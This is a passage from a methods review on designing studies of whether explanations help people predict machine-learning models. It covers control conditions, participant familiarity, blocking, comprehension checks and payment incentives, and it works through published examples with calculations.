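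Another kind of sham is a real explanation that belongs to a different input. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used this with written explanations of electricity forecasts, though their readers were language models, not people. The readers became more confident when given text, whatever its content. A swapped explanation matches the real one in length and style far better than an unrelated heatmap does. But it comes from the same model, so it can still reveal which features generally matter. This control therefore tests whether people need the right explanation for each case, and may understate what explanations teach about the model overall. Baer and colleagues went further, giving separate groups explanations degraded by known amounts.

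### Extra information and extra time

An explanation often brings new facts with it. If a chart shows the model's average output as well as each feature's contribution, people may benefit from the average alone. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) call everything a condition shows its "information content". Listing this content for each condition is a good way to find unintended differences. In their experiments with people, on tasks other than forward simulation, every group of 20 had 15 training cases and 15 test cases, with feedback after every five training cases, and only the explanation differed between conditions.

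Lukassen and colleagues asked language models to estimate the size of each forecast's error, and added information step by step. This isn't forward simulation, but the design would carry over. With only the forecast and its inputs, the models were right 35.8% of the time. Adding both SHAP values and general error statistics raised this to 41.7%, and adding a written explanation of those same figures lowered it to 39.2%. The written explanation seems to add 3.4 points when compared with the forecast and inputs alone, but to subtract 2.5 when compared with the condition that had the same figures. Neither difference is significant, but the example shows how the choice of comparison can reverse a result.

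Interactive explanations raise the same problem, because people who can adjust an explanation usually see more of the model's behaviour than people with a fixed display. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tried to equalise this exposure in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*. They gave 64 students 30 minutes with an artificial classifier and ten cases. Students could request ten small changes that would flip the output for any case, as often as they liked. Settings controlled which features were likely to change. These settings stayed fixed in one group, the computer varied them at random in another, and students in the third set them with sliders.

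Understanding hardly differed between the interfaces, with average scores of 7.7, 7.7 and 7.4 out of 10. This suggests that earlier benefits of interactive explanations may have come partly from the extra information. Kölmel and colleagues equalised what people could see, but what people chose to look at still varied. Students with sliders scored about twice as high as students with fixed settings on a count of cases opened and explanations requested (124 against 63). Time per case ranged from 52 seconds with sliders to 114 with random settings. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can compare the interfaces but can't show that any of them taught people about the classifier.

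Studies should report how long participants take in every condition, since time is easy to record. Colin and colleagues give average times for the six heatmap methods but not for the baseline or the sham. On huskies, the Grad-CAM group was the fastest of the six at 169 seconds, so extra time can't explain why it beat the other heatmaps. Extra time could still explain part of its advantage over the baseline.

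Explanations may improve people's predictions by making them study the examples for longer. That is a real benefit to a user, but it isn't evidence that the content was informative. Fixing the viewing time rules out this effect, but it puts long explanations at a disadvantage. Whether to fix it depends on whether the claim is about the benefit to users or the content of the explanations.

### Order and carry-over

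When each person goes through several conditions, the order can affect the result. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which equal numbers of people start with each condition. This evens out the effects of tiredness and warming up, but people still remember what they read in earlier conditions.

In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), 24 students worked with two kinds of explanation, a list of weights and a decision tree, in random order. On each trial they predicted the model's output without the explanation and then again with it. One student said that seeing the weights made no difference because he could "remember the whole thing". After the first trial, his predictions without the explanation were therefore no longer a baseline. This did no harm in that study because it looked at how people reason and didn't report their accuracy.

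When the same people predict the model with and without explanations, a study can underestimate the benefit of explanations if people retain what they learned from them. Suppose half of the participants start without explanations and score 60%, then score 70% with them. The other half start with explanations and score 70%, then score 68% without them. The average scores are 70% with explanations and 64% without, so a benefit of 10 points looks like one of 6.

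Counterbalancing works better for comparing two methods on unrelated models, because what participants learn in the first round helps them little in the second. Separate groups are safer for comparing explanations with no explanations on the same model.

### The same people or separate groups

Separate groups avoid practice and carry-over, but they need more people, because differences between individuals no longer cancel out. In the anomaly study's SHAP group, scores on a single test had a standard deviation of 14.9 points, and changes from the first test to the second had a standard deviation of 13.8. The table uses these figures to show how many participants each design would need to estimate an effect with a standard error of 2 points. A round is one set of learning examples followed by one test.

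| Design | Calculation | Participants | Rounds in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people before and after, no control group | 13.8² / 2² | 48 | 96 |
| Separate groups, one test each | 4 × 14.9² / 2² | 222 | 222 |
| Explanation group and repetition group, two tests each | 4 × 13.8² / 2² | 190 | 380 |

The first design needs far fewer people, but it can't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of practice. Adding a repetition group solves this, but it removes most of the saving in people and makes the total number of rounds the highest of the three designs. Adjusting each person's second score for the first would reduce this design to about 150 people and 300 rounds. Separate groups are therefore the better choice for a researcher who pays participants by the hour. Testing each person twice may be better when the study needs specialists, such as radiologists or loan officers,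 and only a few are available.

People tested twice on the same items may also remember their first answers and repeat them, which makes the scores steadier but can hide what they have learned since. Using new items in the second test avoids this, provided half of the participants get the two sets in the opposite order.

Random assignment makes separate groups comparable at the start, but the comparison can become biased if more people are lost from one group than another. Colin and colleagues excluded anyone who, during the experiment, failed a check question whose answer was still on the screen. If a useless heatmap made people careless, more of the sham group would fail the check, and those who remained would be unusually careful. Reporting exclusions for each condition would reveal any such imbalance.

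They also point out that, with separate groups, later researchers can test a new method alone and compare it with those already tested. This costs only about $50 per task, but it gives up random assignment, because the new participants are recruited at a different time and perhaps from a different population. Adding a new baseline group of 30 would cost about another $50 per task and would be worth it.

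### When the control group skips the prediction task

Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2020), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, tested explanations of a model that forecasts monthly sales for a Dutch retailer's shops. About 4% of its forecasts had large errors. For such a forecast, the explanation listed the five most important inputs, such as advertising costs and floor area, and the range in which each would normally lead to a reasonable forecast. The 44 people in the treatment group saw the inputs and the explanation and had to say whether the error would be large. On each of two such questions, 84.1% were right.

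The 31 people in the control group never answered these questions. In a trial run, people without explanations had found them confusing, so the researchers instead showed the control group the outcome and asked whether they had enough information to say why it had happened. As a result, there is no control score to compare with the 84.1% scored by people who saw explanations. That score is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but people who knew the business might have recognised an unusual shop from its figures alone. The explanations could have added about 4 points if people would have scored 80% without them, or about 34 if they would have scored 50%.

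Two control groups could have prevented the confusion. One could have studied a few shops with their inputs and outcomes, so that it could answer the questions without any ranges. The other, a sham group, could have seen ranges taken from other shops.

Both groups answered the same opinion questions, and the treatment group agreed significantly more often that they understood why the model makes large errors. A sham explanation might also increase self-reported understanding. Lucic and colleagues recruited the control group after the treatment group, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The groups' initial attitudes to the model did not differ significantly, but random assignment would have better protected against other differences between them.

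### Controls and the alternatives they exclude

| Control | Alternative explanation it excludes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline group with the same examples and the same prediction task | People learned from the examples alone, or the items were easy | Explanations may hold attention for longer |
| Repetition group that does every round without explanations | Practice, a second look at the items, tiredness | The explanation group may still try harder |
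| Sham explanation | People tried harder because there was more to look at | The sham may mislead people, or contain real information |
| Comparison group with the same facts in another form | The benefit came from extra facts and not from the explanation | People may look at different amounts of what is available |
| Equal viewing time | People with explanations studied for longer | Long explanations are at a disadvantage |
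| Separate groups, recruited together and assigned at random | Order, carry-over, differences in who takes part | Uneven exclusions, and more noise for the same number of people |
| Counterbalanced order | One condition benefits from coming first or last | People remember explanations in later rounds |

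## Choosing participants and measuring what they already know

Random assignment balances groups on average, but groups of a dozen people can easily differ in what they already know. Participants may be familiar with the explanation format, machine learning or the subject matter, but few know all three. For example, a loan officer who knows why borrowers default may never have seen a SHAP chart, while a data scientist who reads such charts every week may know nothing about lending.

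### Three kinds of prior familiarity

People who know an explanation format can use it from the first example, while newcomers are still working out what the bars and colours mean, so explanations will seem to work better in a group with more experienced readers. But experience with one format can mislead people about another. Schoenegger and colleagues told their students that blue words raised the model's confidence in a LIME explanation but lowered it in a SHAP explanation. A student who knew SHAP and received LIME could have misread whether each word raised or lowered the model's confidence. If nobody in a study can read the format, the explanations will show no benefit even if they describe the model accurately.

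Familiarity with machine learning affects what people can learn without explanations. Someone who knows that image classifiers often rely on backgrounds might work out how the husky classifier behaves from the examples alone. This raises baseline accuracy and leaves less room for explanations to improve it, so a study of specialists can miss a benefit that other people would get.

Participants who know the subject matter predict the model more accurately whenever the model is usually right. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, participants matched the model on 70% to 76% of reviews before they saw any explanations. The researchers think people could tell for themselves whether a review was about chocolate bars. They also suspect that some participants kept using their own judgment, despite several reminders to predict the model.

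Subject knowledge can also distract people from the explanations. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) used a model that sorted Boston homes into three price classes. In a trial run, participants relied on their prior beliefs about features such as the crime rate instead of reading the LIME or SHAP explanations. For the main study, the researchers renamed the five features F1 to F5.

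### What studies of expertise have found

Professional experience doesn't guarantee that people can read an explanation. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 197 people who worked with machine learning. Each saw charts from SHAP or from a generalized additive model, a model simple enough to plot one feature at a time. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a tutorial. For about half of the participants, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. More experienced participants were less easily misled.

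The researchers also watched 11 data scientists use the tools on data with planted faults. For one fault, they replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, which produced a spike in the chart at that age. One participant noticed the spike but concluded that it "makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six faults, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

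Other work with practitioners supports this. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of the ten practitioners interviewed managed to use a new tool but struggled with background concepts such as prior class probabilities. The researchers concluded that even experienced users need well-designed tutorials. Kaur (2024) later cited several studies in which both practitioners and lay people misused such tools and trusted them too much.

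The direction of the effect may depend on the method. Among the 46 people Jalali and colleagues tested, those with more years of experience in machine learning scored higher with SHAP but lower with LIME. Experienced, confident people often answered the LIME questions quickly, and people who took longer did better. If this pattern is real, testing specialists could favour SHAP, while testing beginners could favour LIME. The evidence is weak because each method had fewer than 25 users, the paper gives no figures for these relationships, and the scores combined predictions with questions about how features influence the output.

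Two further studies disagree about whether background matters, perhaps because they measured different things. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reports a case study in which people with technical knowledge of computing differed markedly from others in how confident they felt and how understandable they found the explanations. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) tested understanding directly in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*. They gave 149 people 20 minutes with a classifier of toxic comments and its LIME explanations, then a 12-question test worth 15 marks. Each extra point of self-rated AI experience was associated with a change of −0.13 marks (95% interval roughly −0.6 to +0.3). Scores fell more clearly with age, by about 1.3 marks for every 20 years.

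This is good evidence that small differences in experience among lay people don't matter much, at least for this classifier. We can't infer much from it about specialists, because nobody rated their experience above 6 on a scale of 0 to 10, and about 95% rated it between 1 and 4. The test also covered the interface and wasn't a forward-simulation test.

### Thirty-six students and three detectors

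Schoenegger and colleagues tested 36 students who were studying computer science or had a background in it, but 27 of them had never worked with explanation methods.

Participants predicted how three detectors of machine writing would label answers of 50 to 150 words to questions on topics such as finance and medicine. Some answers were written by people and some by ChatGPT. One detector was trained on ChatGPT answers and was right on 99% of the texts. Another was trained on the output of GPT-2, an older language model, and was right on 92%. The third, DetectGPT, needs no training examples. The researchers used a reduced version of it to save time, and it was right on 74%. They also had to weaken Anchor, accepting rules that held for 75% of altered texts instead of the usual 95%, because the standard version often ran for over an hour on a single text.

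Each student worked with one detector and one explanation method, with four students in each of the nine combinations. They studied 18 texts and made predictions about 18 others, both before and after seeing explanations of the first 18.

The researchers paired each learning example with a test item that had a similar explanation, because a student can apply what an explanation shows only if something similar appears in the test. For LIME and SHAP, they compared texts by the words that most influenced the detector's output, then chose pairs from the most similar ones to cover as many of these words as possible. For Anchor, they looked for texts that shared a rule and received the same output, and preferred pairs with more words in common. Each method supplied six of a detector's 18 pairs, and everyone with that detector saw the same texts.

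Pairing made the explanations only moderately more relevant to the test. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity of paired LIME and SHAP explanations was between 0.24 and 0.38, compared with 0.11 to 0.22 for random pairs. The selection should have favoured the explanations, so the lack of improvement in accuracy is stronger evidence against them than it would have been with random pairs. If accuracy had risen, the gain might not have carried over to texts chosen at random.

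The table gives simulation accuracy before and after explanations, in per cent.

| Detector | Detector's own accuracy | LIME | Anchor | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ChatGPT answers | 99% | 75.0 → 68.1 | 70.8 → 76.4 | 77.8 → 84.7 |
| Trained on GPT-2 output | 92% | 68.1 → 56.9 | 56.9 → 58.3 | 66.7 → 68.1 |
| DetectGPT | 74% | 79.2 → 68.1 | 80.6 → 75.0 | 81.9 → 80.6 |
| All three | | 74.1 → 64.4 | 69.4 → 69.9 | 75.5 → 77.8 |

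Each figure in the bottom row comes from 216 predictions. Anchor raised the number of correct predictions by one and SHAP raised it by five, while LIME lowered it by 21. LIME lowered accuracy with all three detectors, although students rated it the most useful method.

Schoenegger and colleagues balanced the test items by the detector's output but not by whether the detector was right. They couldn't have balanced by correctness for the most accurate detector, because it was wrong on only about three of the 305 texts. A student who could tell ChatGPT's writing from a person's would have matched this detector almost perfectly without knowing anything about how it worked. Balancing by correctness might have been possible for the other two detectors, which made roughly 24 and 79 errors, though the pairing would have made it harder.

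The DetectGPT results suggest that students weren't only judging the texts for themselves. Before seeing explanations, they matched DetectGPT's answers on 80.6% of items, averaged over the three methods. Someone who always knew the true source would match it on 74% of randomly chosen texts. Either the students had learned something about the detector from the examples, or the pairing had selected texts on which the detector made fewer mistakes.

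The paper breaks the results down by method and by detector, but not by familiarity. It also doesn't report how many of the nine students with experience of explanation methods were in each group. These students could have affected the comparison considerably.

### An imbalance that looks like an effect

Suppose 36 people, nine of them experienced, are split into three groups of 12. By chance, six of the experienced people end up in group A, two in group B and one in group C. Everyone gets equally good explanations. Novices match the model on 70% of items before and after reading the explanations, and experienced people go from 80% to 95%.

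| Group | Experienced | Novices | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 75.00% | 82.50% | 7.50 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 71.67% | 74.17% | 2.50 |
| C | 1 | 11 | 70.83% | 72.08% | 1.25 |

Group A gains 6.25 points more than group C, although the methods do not differ. Each experienced person gains 15 extra points, and the groups' shares of experienced people differ by 5/12, which accounts for the gap (15 × 5/12 = 6.25).

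Subtracting people's scores before they see explanations from their scores afterward removes any advantage that is the same in both rounds. If the experienced people had scored 80% in both rounds, group A would still have started ahead, but every group's gain would have been zero. Subtraction doesn't remove an advantage that appears only once people see explanations, because that advantage is part of the gain. Experience with the explanation format probably gives this kind of advantage, since it doesn't help until there is an explanation to read.

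Such imbalances aren't rare. When 36 participants, nine of them experienced, are randomly split into three groups of 12, the group with the most experienced people has at least five more of them than the group with the fewest about 9% of the time. The gap is at least three about 43% of the time, which would produce a false difference of at least 3.75 points in this example.

In the detector study, SHAP's gain exceeded Anchor's by only 1.9 points, a difference that uneven experience could easily explain. The 12-point gap between SHAP and LIME is harder to explain this way. Even if all nine experienced students had been in the SHAP group and had each gained 15 points more than the others, that would have produced a gap of only 11.25 points.

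### Asking, testing and blocking

The easiest remedy is to ask people about their experience when they sign up. Kaur and colleagues' questionnaire is a good example because it covers all three kinds of familiarity. They asked participants how long they had used machine learning and how much of their daily work involved it, how familiar they were with the explanation method and roughly how many hours they had used it, and how well they knew the dataset. Hours of use are probably more informative than a rating from 1 to 7, since people interpret rating scales differently.

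A short test is better still, because people are poor judges of their own understanding. In the study by Nimmo and colleagues, the correlation between people's self-rated understanding of the system and their test scores was 0.01. Jalali and colleagues asked 12 questions on topics such as probability distributions before their main task, but they compared scores on the task with years of experience instead of with the answers to those questions. To check whether participants can read the explanation format, one chart and one question with a definite answer would be enough. To check their knowledge of the subject matter, researchers can ask them to classify a few cases themselves, such as deciding whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. This shows how accurate their own judgment is, but it may also encourage them to keep using it, so it is best done on an earlier day.

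The researcher has to do all of this before people see the explanations, because the study itself will teach them about the format. It should also be done before assigning people to groups, so that the researcher can block on the result. Blocking means dividing people by familiarity and then assigning them at random within each division. In the example above, each group would get three experienced people and nine novices. All three groups would gain 3.75 points, and the false difference would disappear.

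The detector study had nine experienced students and nine combinations of method and detector, so it could have assigned exactly one experienced student and three novices to each combination without recruiting more participants. If people sign up one at a time, the researcher can prepare a shuffled list of conditions for each level of experience and give each participant the next entry on the appropriate list.

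Another option is to recruit only novices or only specialists, which removes most of the imbalance and some of the noise. This suits a tool meant for one kind of user, but the result applies only to that kind of user. Blocking is better if the explanations are for a mixed audience.

### Tutorials and comprehension checks

A tutorial reduces differences in familiarity with the format by teaching everyone to read it. Schoenegger and colleagues used an imaginary detector that labels texts as "example" or "not an example". Their LIME instructions showed how each word of a short sentence was scored, explained the colours, and pointed out which words mattered more. An unrelated example is sensible because it teaches people to read the explanations without telling them anything more about the model under test.

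A tutorial may still fail, as it did for many of the professionals Kaur and colleagues surveyed. A comprehension check shows whether it worked. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) showed people weights for several measurements of a patient and asked which would have the biggest effect on the patient's health. The right answer was the measurement with the largest weight, positive or negative. This question tests whether people can read the explanation, and it doesn't tell them how to use it to make predictions.

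Only 156 of the 287 people recruited for that research passed the checks. Excluding the others makes a null result easier to interpret, because it can't be due to people misreading the weights. But the result then applies only to the 54% of recruits who could read the weights after brief instructions. A company that planned to show the same explanations to all its customers would also want results for the other 46%.

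When one explanation format is harder to read than another, a comprehension check is likely to exclude more people from the harder format's group, which can bias the comparison. Suppose half of the recruits are quick and would score 90% with either of two explanation methods, and the other half are slow and would score 60% with either. Everyone passes the check for the simple method, but only the quick recruits pass the check for the difficult one. The group with the simple method then averages 75% and the group with the difficult method averages 90%. The difficult method appears 15 points better only because its check excluded the slow recruits.

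One way to prevent this is to give everyone the same check before assignment, with sample explanations in every format the study uses. Another is to let people who fail reread the tutorial and retake the check, then keep everyone in the main analysis. A study that does exclude people after assignment should report the results both with and without them.

### Invented domains

Tutorials don't address what participants already know about the subject matter. Researchers can remove the influence of that knowledge by inventing a domain, much as Baer and colleagues did with artificial curves. Nofshin and colleagues had participants diagnose extraterrestrial patients as healthy or sick from imaginary traits such as glow. The researchers wrote a formula that determined the diagnosis, and participants had to learn from ten examples how to predict it. The researchers also replaced every mention of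 AI with an "alien researcher" who gave advice, so that people's attitudes to AI wouldn't affect the results.

Hiding feature names, as Jalali and colleagues did, has a similar effect and lets researchers keep a real model and real data. But an explanation with abstract names, such as "F3 lowers the probability", is harder to remember than "glow is bad for health". This could matter a lot if researchers remove the explanations before the test.

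Numerical skill can affect participants' scores even when the domain is invented. The alien task required people to combine several measurements with their weights, and Nofshin and colleagues found that predicting the diagnosis took more mental arithmetic than their other tasks. In one condition, some people scored close to 30 out of 30 and others about 15, the score expected from guessing. Explanations stayed visible during the test, so people who were comfortable with the arithmetic could work out many of the answers. A study like this should measure numerical skill beforehand and block on it.

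Invented domains are less realistic, because outside the laboratory people combine explanations with what they already know. A doctor who sees that a model relies on a patient's room number will recognise the fault at once, but participants have no prior knowledge of imaginary aliens that would help them spot a similar fault. Invented domains are therefore best for testing whether people can learn a model's rule from a type of explanation. A study of whether explanations help doctors predict a medical model needs doctors and real cases, with test items balanced between those the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

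### Reporting results by subgroup

Blocking makes a comparison fair, but the average gain still depends on who took part. In the example with nine experienced people out of 36, explanations add 3.75 points overall. The gain would be zero in a sample of only novices and 15 points in a sample of only experienced people. Each figure would be correct for its sample, but readers who want to know whether explanations would help a particular audience need the results for each level of experience.

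Small studies can't estimate subgroup differences precisely. If score changes vary as much as they did in the SHAP group of the chocolate-bar study, a comparison of nine experienced people with 27 novices has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Within a single method, with three experienced people and nine novices, the margin is about 18 points. A margin of 5 points would require roughly 60 people at each experience level. Smaller studies should still publish their subgroup figures so that others can combine them, but shouldn't draw conclusions from them.

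The chocolate-bar study shows how tempting such conclusions can be. It reports changes in accuracy for five fields of study:

| Field | Participants | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and architecture | 87 | 76.3% | 73.9% | −2.4 |
| Social and legal sciences | 77 | 72.2% | 69.5% | −2.7 |
| Natural sciences | 33 | 70.9% | 75.4% | +4.5 |
| Arts and humanities | 23 | 68.7% | 67.8% | −0.9 |
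| Health sciences | 17 | 72.0% | 71.3% | −0.7 |

The natural scientists were the only group to improve, but the 95% interval for their change runs from about −0.3 to +9.3 points. Theirs is also the best of five results, and the largest of several chance differences often looks impressive. Field of study is a crude measure, too. If technical training helped people use the explanations, the engineers should also have improved.

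Researchers should choose subgroups before they see the scores. Nofshin and colleagues used a computer simulation to predict 17 differences between types of explanation. Seven appeared among all their participants, and 13 among the top-scoring half of each condition. Explanations may therefore differ more for people who find a workable strategy. But this subgroup was selected by score, so the comparison doesn't show which people will benefit from an explanation. A subgroup of people who had passed a numeracy test beforehand would have shown this.

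### When researchers take part in their own study

The most extreme case of prior familiarity is a participant who helped build the system. *INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that explains language-processing models through conversation. Users can ask, for instance, which words mattered or what change would alter the output. Six people used the program to try to predict the models' outputs. Four had co-written the paper, and the other two were student assistants at the same institute who had already explored the program in an earlier task.

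Each person received nine cases and could request several explanations before making a prediction. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 95%, depending on the type of explanation used. The authors knew the program, its explanations and the purpose of the study, and may have had a good idea of how the models usually behaved. The study also had no baseline condition. Accuracy was highest with the written explanations, but a language model wrote these after being given the output to justify, so they may have leaked the answer.

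Feldhus and colleagues report who took part, so readers can discount the figures. But the two students made only 18 of the 54 predictions, so if the authors' predictions were left out, the rest would be too few to give a usable result. Researchers can help in a pilot by finding confusing instructions and faulty items, but their answers, and those of colleagues who know what the study is meant to show, don't belong in the data.

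## Paying participants for correct predictions

People who could learn from an explanation may not bother to. Hase and Bansal paid their students $15 an hour, Colin and colleagues paid $1.40 per person, Schoenegger and colleagues paid €10, and Baer and colleagues paid £3. Research assistants on monthly salaries tested the program by Feldhus and colleagues. Without a bonus, these payments are flat, so someone who works out the model's rule earns no more than someone who guesses. An accuracy bonus adds money for each correct prediction.

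### What flat payment does to a result

When participants are paid a flat rate, simulation accuracy can't show whether a null result occurred because the explanations taught people nothing or because people didn't read them closely enough to learn.

Flat payment doesn't prevent all learning. Colin and colleagues paid participants a flat $1.40, and the best heatmaps still raised accuracy by about 20 points on huskies and wolves. But those heatmaps obviously mark the snow, and learning a subtler rule might take more effort than participants would make for $1.40.

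Flat payment can also put the explanation group at a disadvantage. If a study pays everyone $3 and the baseline group needs 15 minutes, that group earns $12 an hour. The explanation group must also read 15 explanations at 20 seconds each, so its session takes 20 minutes and pays $9 an hour. Anyone in that group who wants to earn $12 an hour has to skip the explanations the study is meant to test.

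An hourly rate removes this penalty, but it still gives participants no reason to concentrate. Researchers can instead time both groups in a pilot and set each group's payment to give the same hourly rate. They should then assign people to groups after sign-up, because different advertised payments could attract different people.

### How large a bonus has to be

For a participant whose time is worth $12 an hour, thinking about one test item for 30 seconds costs $0.10. If this raises the chance of a correct prediction from 50% to 70%, the participant earns, on average, an extra 0.2 times the bonus for a correct answer. Money alone therefore justifies the effort only if that bonus is more than $0.50.

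Effort spent on the learning examples is more productive because it helps with every test item. Five minutes of study costs $1.00. If it raises accuracy from 50% to 70% on 20 test items, it produces four more correct predictions, so the threshold falls to $0.25 for each.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a general formula for people who can either accept an AI's advice or solve a problem themselves. It carries over to forward simulation if guessing takes the place of accepting advice. A participant who cares only about money will guess when

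P(guess) ≥ P(effort) − λ / (γ + β)

P(guess) and P(effort) are the chances of being right by guessing and by thinking, λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. With λ = $0.10, γ = $0.50 and no penalty, the last term is 0.20, so thinking with 70% accuracy and guessing with 50% accuracy are equally attractive. With a reward of only $0.10, the last term is 1, and no improvement in accuracy could justify the 30 seconds.

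The next table shows how much time a 20-point gain in accuracy is worth at different bonuses to someone who values their time at $12 an hour.

| Bonus per correct prediction | Time worth spending on one test item | Time worth spending on the learning examples (20 test items) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 3 seconds | 1 minute |
| $0.10 | 6 seconds | 2 minutes |
| $0.25 | 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| $0.50 | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |

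Bonuses in recent studies of people working with AI are near the top of this table. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) paid $5.00 for about 25 minutes, or $12 an hour, plus $0.10 per correct answer. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) paid $3.00 plus $0.10 for each correct judgment of whether a chatbot's reply was toxic, with a maximum bonus of $2.80 for 28 replies. At these rates, a participant who cared only about money would spend very little time on each question.

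Few people think only of the money. Many like being right or feel they owe the researcher an honest try, so a small bonus may still help by showing them what counts as success. The calculation is most useful for ruling out the claim that a few cents per item made the stakes high.

A bonus doesn't have to make a study more expensive. For a 30-minute session with 20 test items, a researcher could replace a flat $6.00 with $3.00 guaranteed and $0.25 per correct prediction. A participant who gets 12 right still earns $6.00, while one who guesses averages $5.50 and one who gets 14 right earns $6.50.

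The same bonus can motivate one group more than another. If five minutes of study raises accuracy by 20 points with the explained examples but only 5 points with the unexplained ones, the baseline group needs $1.00 per correct prediction before studying pays. A bonus of $0.50 would give only the explanation group a financial reason to study. Some of the difference in accuracy would then come from extra study time, which is another reason to record how long each group spends on the examples.

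### What happens when researchers add money

Older research gives little reason to expect large gains from paying participants. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments and found that the most common result was no effect on average performance. Money helped most often on judgment tasks where extra effort improves the answer. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, found that online workers did more work for higher pay but didn't do it better. Holstein and colleagues cite a similar finding by Ho and colleagues (2015) that paying for performance improves quality only on tasks where extra effort improves the result. In a forward-simulation test, effort probably improves predictions when the explanations contain something to learn, but a bonus won't help when they don't.

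Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions often pay participants bonuses but rarely examine the effects. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 such studies with paid online participants, published up to November 2023. Of these, 52 offered a bonus, 47 of them on top of base pay. The review reports that 41 offered base pay alone, though its other counts imply 36. Researchers mostly chose the amounts by rule of thumb. Only 12 papers discussed how the payment might have affected the results, and eight didn't mention payment.

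The most useful comparison for a study designer comes from Chang and colleagues, who ran one pilot without a bonus and another with one. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, some alone and some with a chatbot's help. The first pilot had 100 participants. The second had 60, who could earn up to $1.30 on top of the $5.00 base pay. Average accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of the 27 combinations of three mathematics question sets, three chatbots and three ways of answering, but the overall improvement was only 3 percentage points. Conversations with the chatbot were also slightly longer with the bonus.

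If the bonus had no effect and the comparisons were independent, 19 or more would favour it about 2.6% of the time. But the comparisons aren't independent, because the same people contributed to several of them. The researchers also ran the pilots separately instead of randomly assigning people to them. The results are therefore modest evidence that the bonus helped at all, and better evidence that its effect wasn't large.

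Holstein and colleagues did assign people at random, and their results show that small sums can change behaviour a great deal without changing accuracy much. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw an AI's answer and could either accept it or solve the problem themselves. All three groups could earn at most £1.80 in rewards, under different rules:

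| | Standard reward | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any correct answer | £0.06 | £0.03 | £0.03 |
| Extra for solving it oneself correctly | None | £0.03 | £0.06, only when the AI's confidence was low |
| Share of cases in which people accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Three pence was enough to make people stop accepting the AI's answers, but accuracy changed by only about one point in either direction. The accuracy differences are also less certain than the published p-values (below .001) suggest. For the static bonus, the paper reports a standardised difference of 0.10 and a t statistic of 6.0. With 60 people per group, a difference of that size would normally give a t of about 0.5, so the weighting in the analysis probably treated the data as a much larger sample. The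 fall in acceptance is so large that this problem does not cast doubt on it.

Some participants collected the static bonus by choosing to solve the problem and then submitting the AI's answer. The rate of matching answers was 45% with the static bonus and 17% with the standard reward. Some matches must have been honest, since anyone who recognises a photograph will agree with the AI when it is right. But participants also described the tactic, and one wrote of solving tasks "in order to receive the bonus" even when the AI was correct. A forward-simulation study that paid people to open explanations or spend time on them would invite similar behaviour, so the bonus should depend only on correct predictions.

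These results suggest that flat payment could hide an effect of a few points but probably not one of 20. If a bonus raised every group's score by 3 points, the difference between groups would stay the same, so flat payment matters only if a bonus would help one group more than the other. To test this, a researcher could randomly assign people to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without a bonus. If scores vary as much as they did in the chocolate-bar study, estimating how much the bonus changes the benefit of explanations, with a standard error of 2 points, would take about 890 people, four times as many as the basic comparison. Most researchers will find it easier to offer everyone a bonus.

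### Choosing a payout rule

The simplest rule is to pay participants a fixed amount for each correct prediction, so that every item counts equally. The review by Kaur and colleagues also describes several alternatives, each with drawbacks in a forward-simulation study.

A study can pay a single bonus for passing a threshold, such as $5.00 for accuracy above 65%. On a 20-item test, this requires 14 correct predictions. Someone with a 50% chance on each item reaches 14 about 6% of the time, and someone with a 70% chance reaches it 61% of the time. Raising accuracy from 50% to 70% increases the expected bonus by about $2.75, compared with $1.00 if the study pays $0.25 per correct prediction. But raising it from 50% to 55% adds only about $0.36, because most people at that level would still get fewer than 14 right. If the baseline group is near 50% and the explanation group near 65%, the baseline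 group has much less reason to try, so the threshold can widen the gap in accuracy between the groups.

Another method is to pick one item at random after the test and pay only if the participant predicted that item correctly. A $1.00 prize for one of 20 items has the same average value as $0.05 for each correct prediction. Participants learn almost nothing from the payment about how they did on the other items, which helps if there is another round. Some people may care less about a prize that depends partly on luck.

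Penalties strengthen the incentive without raising the total cost. In one study in the review, participants gained 5 cents for a correct answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one, so a correct answer paid 7 cents more than a wrong one. But participants who are given poor explanations lose money through no fault of their own. Researchers who use penalties should at least guarantee the base pay.

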